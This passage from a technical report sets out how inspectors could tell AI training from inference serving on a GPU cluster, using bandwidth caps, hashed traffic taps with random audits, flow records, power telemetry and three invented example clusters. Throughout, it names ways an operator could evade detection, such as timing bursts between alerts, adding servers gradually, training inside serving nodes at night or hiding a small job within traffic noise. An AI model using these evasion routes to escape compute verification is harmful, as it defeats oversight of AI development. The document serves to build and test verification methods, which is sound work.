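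The outgoing figure leaves out most of the packaging around each token. At 250 bytes per token with packaging, the 100,000 output tokens per second that Lucid assumes would need 25 MB/s, which is still under the cap. The traffic would exceed the cap at the 10,000 tokens per second per GPU that Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume. Loading the weights of the 6-terabyte model in Lucid's example into a pod would take more than 13 hours at the capped rate.

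Memory adds a second obstacle to training. Lucid calculates that training a model ten times the size of the one being served would require the memory of 36 to 71 pods, so the pods would have to exchange data within every step. It estimates that the restrictions would make such a run at least 350 times less efficient. Lucid has not built the system, and an AI research tool produced the appendix behind that estimate, so the number is a rough indication at best.

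A fixed set doesn't prevent training inside one pod. Lucid gives 16 bytes per weight as the conventional memory requirement for training, so a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need 10.7 TB, which fits in the pod's 13.5 TB. At the training speed assumed earlier, 1,600 tokens per second per GPU, 72 GPUs would take about four years to process 15 trillion tokens. Newer chips would shorten that, and fine-tuning needs far less data. The limit therefore hinders large runs mainly by slowing them. It also allows reinforcement learning, since weight updates like Cursor's average only about 8 MB/s.

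According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering company Amodo has prototyped some of the hardware, using programmable network cards to limit the bandwidth of a tray (a shelf of GPUs in a rack). This could suit racks whose trays exchange model traffic over NVLink, but it would not suit a replica that sends its expert traffic through the capped cards.

### Recording traffic instead of counting it

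Network taps can supply the evidence that byte counts lack, by recording the data or committing the operator to a record of it.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device for all links between a data center and the outside world. The device sits behind the gateway that decrypts requests. It hashes the traffic and passes only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator keeps the original data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility. That facility reruns the declared computation on the recorded prompts and checks whether it produces the recorded answers.

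Because hashes reveal almost nothing about the content, the inspector doesn't need to see users' conversations. Random checks also keep the amount of recomputation low. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in $k$ checks is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic the cluster handles. Storage is a larger burden. The 256-GPU unit described earlier streams 96 MB/s, so its operator would have to keep more than 8 TB of output per day.

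This approach also allows checks that a bandwidth limit doesn't. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes using recorded traffic to check that a cluster ran only approved models, as well as to separate inference from training. Two models of the same size could produce almost identical byte counts, but rerunning them would give different answers.

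Reruns do not always match exactly. GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order when the batch changes, and rounding then alters the result slightly, so the inspector has to allow small differences. Cankaya and colleagues argue that production systems can avoid this, citing DeepSeek's software, which produces identical results regardless of the batch. Their device is still a design, and a Python simulation of it handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical edge link carries 100 gigabits per second, and other researchers have built similar packet-processing devices that reach that speed.

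A tap at the edge also can't detect training whose results never leave. Taps on the scale-out network would solve that problem by capturing activations, caches and gradients directly, and would make the position of the boundary less important, but they are harder to build. nacicankaya lists several unresolved questions about optical taps, including whether the light needs amplifying after the split, and suggests starting with a demonstration on an inference-only cluster.

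### Recovering jobs from flow records

Flow records give more detail than byte counts but less than full recordings. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that they can reveal the structure of a job. The paper's system diagnoses slow training jobs on a large platform that many customers share. Switches copy packet information to a separate server, which produces the flow records.

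LLMPrism works in three stages:

1. It groups GPUs that exchange data during a short period, such as one minute. Tensor-parallel traffic inside a server is missing from the records, so one job may appear as several groups that each use one GPU per server. LLMPrism merges groups that cover exactly the same servers.
2. It classifies each communicating pair of GPUs. Training steps leave longer gaps between flows than the operations within a step do, and a statistical test uses these gaps to find where each step begins. If a pair usually has only one flow size per step, LLMPrism labels it pipeline-parallel. If it has several, LLMPrism labels it data-parallel, meaning that the two GPUs combine gradients.
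3. It reconstructs a timeline for each GPU, using the end of each gradient exchange as the end of a training step.

In the second stage, LLMPrism also corrects for missing or noisy data. If GPU A combines gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same data-parallel group, so it changes any conflicting label.

On a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, the software found 19 training jobs from one minute of records, and the platform's engineers confirmed them with the users. In five other jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it classified every communicating pair correctly from one minute of data, compared with 96% without the correction. The reconstructed timeline of another 1,024-GPU job differed from the software's own logs by less than 0.3%.

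These results show that flow records can reveal how a training job is organized without access to its code, but not that LLMPrism can recognize training among other workloads. The evaluation included only training jobs, and the first stage treats any group of communicating GPUs as part of a training job. Its 100% accuracy therefore does not measure how often it would mistake serving for training.

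The grouping stage would probably work for a serving replica spread over several servers, but a replica inside one server would leave no flows to group. In disaggregated serving, if prefill servers send caches to many decode servers, the software would soon merge them all into one large group. That group would correspond to the whole service rather than to a single replica.

The classification stage would need more changes. Serving passes often follow one another without the long gaps that mark training steps, so LLMPrism might treat many passes as one step. A serving pipeline sends activations of different sizes as the batch changes, so the current rule would classify it as data-parallel. Expert exchanges and KV caches also vary in size. The software could therefore report gradient synchronization in a cluster that was only serving.

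A version for mixed clusters could keep the grouping stage and then test for a traffic pattern specific to training, in which replicas send each other similar amounts of data at every step. Jiang and colleagues found training steps regular enough for LLMPrism to treat an unusually long one as a sign of a fault. Serving steps usually vary much more, but those of a saturated service can be nearly as regular, so timing alone would not be enough to distinguish the two. The new test would have to be checked on both training and serving jobs.

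### Power and chip telemetry

Measurements of the GPUs themselves are a useful cross-check because they don't depend on where the network boundary runs. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine built-in counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine GPU models. Their classifier averaged 97.6% accuracy on held-out, undisguised workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe to the supply cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on held-out models. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used no examples of training, fitting a model only to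 declared serving and idle time. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, with false alarms in 0.6% of decode periods and 0.1% of idle ones, though all the AI workloads used one small model on one GPU. For a whole facility, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The power data were simulated, with no fixed rhythm in serving, and the method detects any regular cycle in the right range, whether or not training causes it. Deliberate disguise can lower the accuracy of all these methods.

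### The missing dataset

There appears to be no public, labeled dataset of network traffic from both production serving and production training. Several datasets contain part of what a test of separating the two would need. Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute, offers training logs and network traffic from a cluster of 2,000 A100 GPUs, but no serving traffic. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba GPU Cluster Dataset 2023* lists the training jobs that ran on more than 800 servers over two weeks and how the servers were connected. It doesn't include measured traffic, so researchers have to estimate it from assumptions about each job.

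Public records of serving mostly describe requests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) lists an Azure dataset with more than 44 million inference requests over nine days, and a Shanghai AI Lab dataset with 880,000 training and inference jobs. Neither dataset records the resulting packets or flows. Researchers can estimate traffic from them, as earlier sections do, but they can't use those estimates to test the assumptions behind them.

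Labeled packet recordings exist for the user's side of the connection. *ANT* (2026) contains 276,417 flows from AI agents running on client machines, each labeled with what the agent was doing. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* recorded exchanges with models on a laboratory server with two H100s. Neither dataset covers traffic between accelerators in a production cluster.

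Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, used traces of both training and inference to model jobs on up to 4,096 GPUs. They wanted to find out how much jobs would benefit from faster networks, and did not try to classify the workloads.

Labeled telemetry stays private partly because of confidentiality. *TRACE artifact* accompanies a study of how an auditor could detect large training runs from data center telemetry. The researchers ran labeled workloads on a real cluster, but its operator did not agree to let them release the raw telemetry. They published 20,284 synthetic cases instead, and warn that these test whether their software follows its own rules, not how accurately it detects training. Their measurement and workload programs are public, so another operator could use them to produce a shareable labeled dataset.

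## How to judge a cluster from its traffic, with three worked examples

Without a labeled dataset to train a classifier on, an observer has to reason from what causes each kind of traffic. The six steps below start by mapping which machines exchange data and end with any traffic that remains unexplained. No published study has tested the steps together.

Judging a cluster from its traffic requires the wiring plan, about two weeks of port counters from the frontend and scale-out networks, and at least a day of flow records from the scale-out switches. The observer should record running byte totals as well as momentary rates. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that an operator could time bursts to fall between a rate alert's readings, but a running total would still include them.

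### Step 1: Map which accelerators exchange data

Flow records give the number of bytes each pair of GPUs exchanged, and the observer uses them to sort the GPUs into groups. The observer must first remove machines that connect to everything, such as request routers and monitoring servers, because they would join unrelated replicas into one group. vLLM's *Data Parallel Deployment* describes a setup in which a single server receives all the requests and passes them to engines on the other servers.

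A workable rule is to put two GPUs in the same group only if large amounts of data can travel from each to the other, directly or through other GPUs in the group. This rule keeps the GPUs in a ring all-reduce together but separates a prefill group from the decode groups it feeds.

Many groups, each about the size of one replica, with no heavy two-way traffic between groups, suggest serving, although training could still be happening inside each group. One group that covers most of the cluster suggests training, but it could also be a single expert-parallel replica.

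The traffic map of a training run rarely changes. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault monitor that relies on training traffic keeping to a small, fixed set of paths. In six months of production use, 98.2% of the network failures it reported were real. Serving groups can be stable too, but some change size while running. *Elastic Expert Parallelism in vLLM* (vLLM, 2026) describes switching a live deployment to a new set of GPUs and then moving the expert weights. A map that changes with demand is therefore modest evidence of serving.

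### Step 2: Check the direction of the traffic

If a GPU sends $S$ bytes and receives $R$ over several minutes, its imbalance is

$$D = \frac{S - R}{S + R}$$

In a collective operation, members send and receive about the same amount, so $D$ is close to 0. A prefill server with no other scale-out traffic has a $D$ near 1, and a decode server has one near −1.

The observer has to add up each GPU's traffic before calculating $D$, because in a ring all-reduce the traffic between any two neighbors appears to go one way, even though each GPU sends as much as it receives overall. Where expert exchanges make up most of the traffic at the ports, $D$ works better when calculated between whole groups, with $S$ as the bytes one group sends to another and $R$ as the bytes it gets back.

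One-way transfers that vary in size and follow user requests suggest that a cluster is serving. Direction alone isn't enough to tell, because weight loading, checkpoint writes and reinforcement learning updates also run one way. Cache pools can also make a serving cluster look like a training cluster by bringing $D$ back toward 0.

### Step 3: Test whether separate groups move in step

Training replicas have to wait for one another's gradients at every step. According to AWS's guide for its Trainium chips, serving replicas that don't share experts never wait for each other, so one can process a prompt while another generates text.

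An hour of counter readings taken once a second is enough to test for a shared cycle of several seconds. Serving replicas all get busier in the afternoon, so the observer should subtract that common trend before checking whether the remaining bursts line up. Saturated replicas can have steps of almost equal length, but they still drift apart. If two replicas with 50-millisecond steps differ in speed by 0.1%, they will be half a step apart after 25 seconds. Detecting this drift requires packet timing.

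Even with slow counters, the change in traffic after a failure can help distinguish training from serving. When a training replica fails, the others normally have to stop, whereas the router sends a failed serving replica's requests to the remaining replicas, so their traffic rises. According to Karfakis and colleagues, Meta reported more than 400 unexpected interruptions while training Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 GPUs.

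A training run also tends to start all at once. Scher and Thiergart list simultaneous jumps in network traffic, memory use and power as a possible sign of training, but note that an operator could hide them by adding servers gradually. Installing a new model version can produce a similar jump on a serving cluster.

The test applies only between groups, because GPUs that share experts run in step even when serving. It also fails if training replicas rarely synchronize, as in DiLoCo. Scher and Thiergart warn that further progress in distributed training could make this whole approach ineffective.

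### Step 4: Look for a large exchange at a steady interval

Training repeats the same exchange between the same machines. *TopoOpt* (2022) examined hundreds of production training jobs at Meta, most of which ran for more than 10 hours. In the jobs it mapped, the amount of data sent from any one server to another was the same in every iteration. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) describes gradient flows that occur at fixed intervals and are equal in size, reaching gigabytes. According to *HyGra* (2026), traffic between servers under pipeline parallelism rises as small batches enter the pipeline and falls to zero when the last ones leave.

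Flow records from a full day should contain such a pattern if the measured groups are training together in the ordinary way. Its absence is evidence of serving. Training may not leave quiet gaps between exchanges, because the software can overlap the exchanges with computation. Equal flow sizes between the same pairs are a better clue than gaps.

On a serving cluster, expert rebalancing is the traffic most likely to be mistaken for training. vLLM's *Expert Parallel Deployment* sets the rebalancing interval in engine steps rather than seconds, so the time between rebalances changes when demand makes the steps longer or shorter. The transfers also stay within one serving group, whereas training gradients have to travel between replicas.

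### Step 5: Compare internal traffic with outside requests

Hourly totals over two weeks can be fitted to a line:

$$I = a + bU$$

Here $I$ is the internal traffic in an hour, $U$ is the traffic streamed to users in that hour, $b$ is the internal traffic per byte streamed, and $a$ is the internal traffic that would remain without users. A close fit with $a$ near zero suggests serving. A large $a$ suggests other work, as does internal traffic that rises when users leave, because some operators lend idle GPUs to other jobs at night.

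The fit requires demand to vary. A service with users around the world may run at an almost constant load, which makes $a$ impossible to estimate. Longer prompts or more cache reuse change $b$, so a poor fit does not show that the cluster is training. The observer should measure $U$ at the serving machines' frontend ports, so that $U$ includes requests from inside the company. If each replica runs on one server, there is almost no scale-out traffic to fit, but the observer can use GPU power instead.

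### Step 6: Account for what remains

The observer now subtracts known events, such as weight loads, checkpoint writes and rebalancing, and compares the remainder with what training would need. If $r$ replicas train a model with $P$ weights, use $s$ bytes per gradient value and combine the gradients by ring all-reduce, $Q$ bytes of unexplained traffic per replica would be enough for at most

$$n = \frac{Q}{2\,\frac{r-1}{r}\,P\,s}$$

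exchanges. If $n$ is far below the number of exchanges a useful run would need, the remainder is harmless. Compression raises the limit. Introl's *Bandwidth Optimization for Distributed Training* reports that Microsoft's 1-bit Adam method compressed this traffic by 94% for BERT, an older language model, and at that rate the same bytes would allow about 17 times as many exchanges.

Unexplained traffic is a reason to get more records, not proof of training. Similarly, according to MIRI's system overview, a failed check doesn't reveal whether the cause was a fault or an attempt to cheat. The overview recommends that both sides agree in advance on how to investigate. Facility power records can help, but the method of Kimpson and colleagues needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. GPU telemetry can show which machines are responsible, and a packet tap may recover the transmitted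 data.

### How much weight each feature deserves

An observer can easily measure total volume, RDMA use and burstiness, but can learn little about the job from them. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) describes training traffic as bursty but predictable in fine detail, so a burst helps identify the job only if the observer also knows its size, direction and timing.

| Feature | Rating | Reason or condition |
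|---|---|---|
| Total traffic volume | Shared with training | Depends mostly on the model's layout and the measured boundary |
| Use of RDMA | Shared with training | Carries every kind of large transfer |
| Burstiness alone | Shared with training | Gradients, caches and expert exchanges all come in bursts |
| All-reduce or all-to-all within a group | Shared with training | Both jobs need these operations for the forward pass |
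| Many small exchanges with outside clients | Typical of serving | Absent for internal users; a small public service can also mask training |
| Daily cycle in internal traffic | Typical of serving | Absent in batch jobs and some global services |
| Step times that vary with demand | Typical of serving | Disappears when the replicas are saturated |
| Replicas that drift out of step | Typical of serving | Training with rare synchronization also allows it |
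| One-way transfers between groups, with sizes set by prompts | Distinctive of disaggregated serving | Sizes must vary and follow outside requests; generation for reinforcement learning can otherwise look the same |
| Internal traffic proportional to user traffic | Distinctive of serving | Requests must be real, demand must vary and little traffic may remain |
| No large exchange between replicas for weeks | Distinctive of serving on a busy cluster | Rules out ordinary training across the measured boundary, but not inside it |
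| Equal two-way exchange between replicas at a steady interval | Distinctive of training | The observer must first rule out rebalancing and copying of weights |

### Three invented clusters

The clusters below and their readings are invented. Each cluster has 256 GPUs in 32 nodes, with 80 GB of memory and a 400-gigabit scale-out port per GPU. User traffic is calculated at 250 bytes per streamed token.

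| Reading | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts fleet | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streamed to users, afternoon and night | 24 and 6 MB/s | 72 and 24 MB/s | None |
| Sent per scale-out port | 10 kB/s | 14–17 GB/s in the afternoon, a third of that at night | Generation: almost none. Training: 26 GB of gradients every ten minutes, plus pipeline traffic |
| Groups in the flow records | 32 single nodes | Two of 4 nodes and two of 12 | 16 single nodes and one group of 16 |
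| One-way transfers between groups | None | 22.5 GB/s in the afternoon | 2.24 TB every ten minutes |
| Two-way exchange between replicas | None | None | 210 GB sent by each training replica, four times every ten minutes |

### A dense model with one replica per node

Each node serves its own copy of a 70-billion-weight model and generates 3,000 tokens per second in the afternoon and 750 at night. Tensor-parallel traffic stays on NVLink, so the map shows 32 separate nodes, and the observer has no transfers between them to test for direction or interval.

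One event in the two weeks looks suspicious, but it fits the installation of a new model version. One night, all 32 nodes stop within an hour and each receives 140 GB, or 4.5 TB in total. The data only flows in from storage, and the event doesn't happen again.

The ports' background traffic adds up to 97 GB per node over the two weeks. If the nodes were training an 8-billion-weight model together, each would send 31 GB per gradient exchange, so the background could hide only three exchanges, or about 50 with 94% compression. Even a DiLoCo run that synchronized only every two hours would need 168 exchanges. The conclusion that the nodes are not training together therefore holds for any run that synchronizes at least that often.

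Activity inside each node is much less certain. At 16 bytes per weight, a node's 640 GB of memory could hold a training run for a model of up to 40 billion weights, with all its traffic on NVLink. Users need only a quarter as many tokens at night, so the operator could unload the serving model from some nodes and train on them then. Hourly power readings would show whether GPU activity falls with user demand. The built-in GPU counters that Rahman and Tajdari used would be more specific, and their dataset includes 59 training workloads disguised as inference or as something unrelated to machine learning.

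### A disaggregated mixture-of-experts fleet

This fleet serves a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 from two prefill groups of 4 nodes each and two decode groups of 12 nodes each. In the afternoon it receives 160 requests a second, averaging 2,000 prompt tokens and 1,800 output tokens. Each prefill GPU processes 5,000 tokens a second, and each decode GPU generates 1,500.

An observer with only port counters could not classify this cluster. Every port runs at about a third of capacity in both directions, as it might in training. Sending the caches adds only 0.35 GB/s to the 17 GB/s that a prefill GPU already sends, so $D$ is about 0.01.

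Flow records answer most of the question. They separate the four groups and show 22.5 GB/s going from the prefill groups to the decode groups, with very little coming back. The transfers average 141 MB, and their size varies with prompt length. No data passes between the two decode groups. If they were training this model together, each would have to send the other 1.34 TB of gradients per step, or 14 GB per GPU.

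Every 10,000 engine steps, each decode GPU also receives 2.6 GB of expert weights from other GPUs in its group. The interval is about 500 seconds in the afternoon, when a step takes 50 milliseconds, and 300 seconds at night, when a step takes 30. The two decode groups do this at different times, which fits rebalancing but not gradient synchronization.

Internal traffic also rises and falls with traffic to users. The decode nodes exchange about 37,000 bytes for every byte streamed to users, both in the afternoon and at night. We can therefore be confident that the fleet is serving and that its groups are not jointly training this model.

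But heavy serving traffic can hide a smaller training job. A 5% error in the fit would be 0.7 GB/s per decode port in the afternoon. If the 12 nodes of a decode group were also training an 8-billion-weight model, with one replica per node, each port would send 3.7 GB per gradient exchange, so an exchange every five or six seconds would fit within the error. Flow records wouldn't show any new links, because all the GPUs in the group already exchange tokens. The operator would need spare memory and computing time for the training, but traffic volume can't rule it out. With a packet tap, an analyst could separate the connections and look for flows of constant size.

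### A reinforcement-learning job

Half of this cluster generates text and the other half trains on it. The model is dense and has 70 billion weights. Sixteen nodes hold one generation replica each, and the other 16 hold four training replicas of four nodes each. In a ten-minute cycle, the generation nodes spend seven minutes writing 2,048 answers that average 8,000 tokens each. The training nodes then spend three minutes on four weight updates.

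A minute of flow records from the generation phase could be mistaken for traffic from a dense serving cluster with spare capacity, because it would show no large exchanges between nodes and half the nodes idle. An hour of records covers six cycles and includes the training traffic. During each training phase, the four training replicas send one another equal amounts of data four times. At the end of the phase, every generation node receives 140 GB of new weights.

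Like KV caches, the weights flow one way between groups, but each update sends the same amount of data, and sends it to all the generation nodes at once. The weights may also take the same routes every time. The software that Licker and colleagues describe sets which training GPU sends which weights to which generation GPU at the start of a job, and reuses that plan for every update.

We can be confident that the 16 training nodes are training. The weight transfers also link the generation nodes to that training run, although those nodes run serving software and their replicas fall out of sync as they generate text.

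The evidence would be weaker if the generation nodes didn't stop together. In the WeightBridge paper, Jiang and colleagues explain that training for chat quality or safety often uses short answers of similar length, so waiting for them all to finish wastes little time. Agents that write software or browse the web take much longer and finish at very different times, which gives developers a reason to let generation continue during updates. Only the regular weight deliveries would then link the generation nodes to the training run.

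If the training nodes were at another site, the observer could no longer be sure. Sending only the changed values, at the 0.77% reported for DeepSeek-V3.1, would reduce each update to about 3.2 GB. The remaining 16 nodes would look like a batch-generation service that downloads a file every ten minutes. They could be generating text for reinforcement learning, evaluating successive versions of a model, or running one fixed model while downloading new input data. Hashes of the weights in use would show whether the model keeps changing, and traffic or power records from the sending site would show whether a training run is producing the files.
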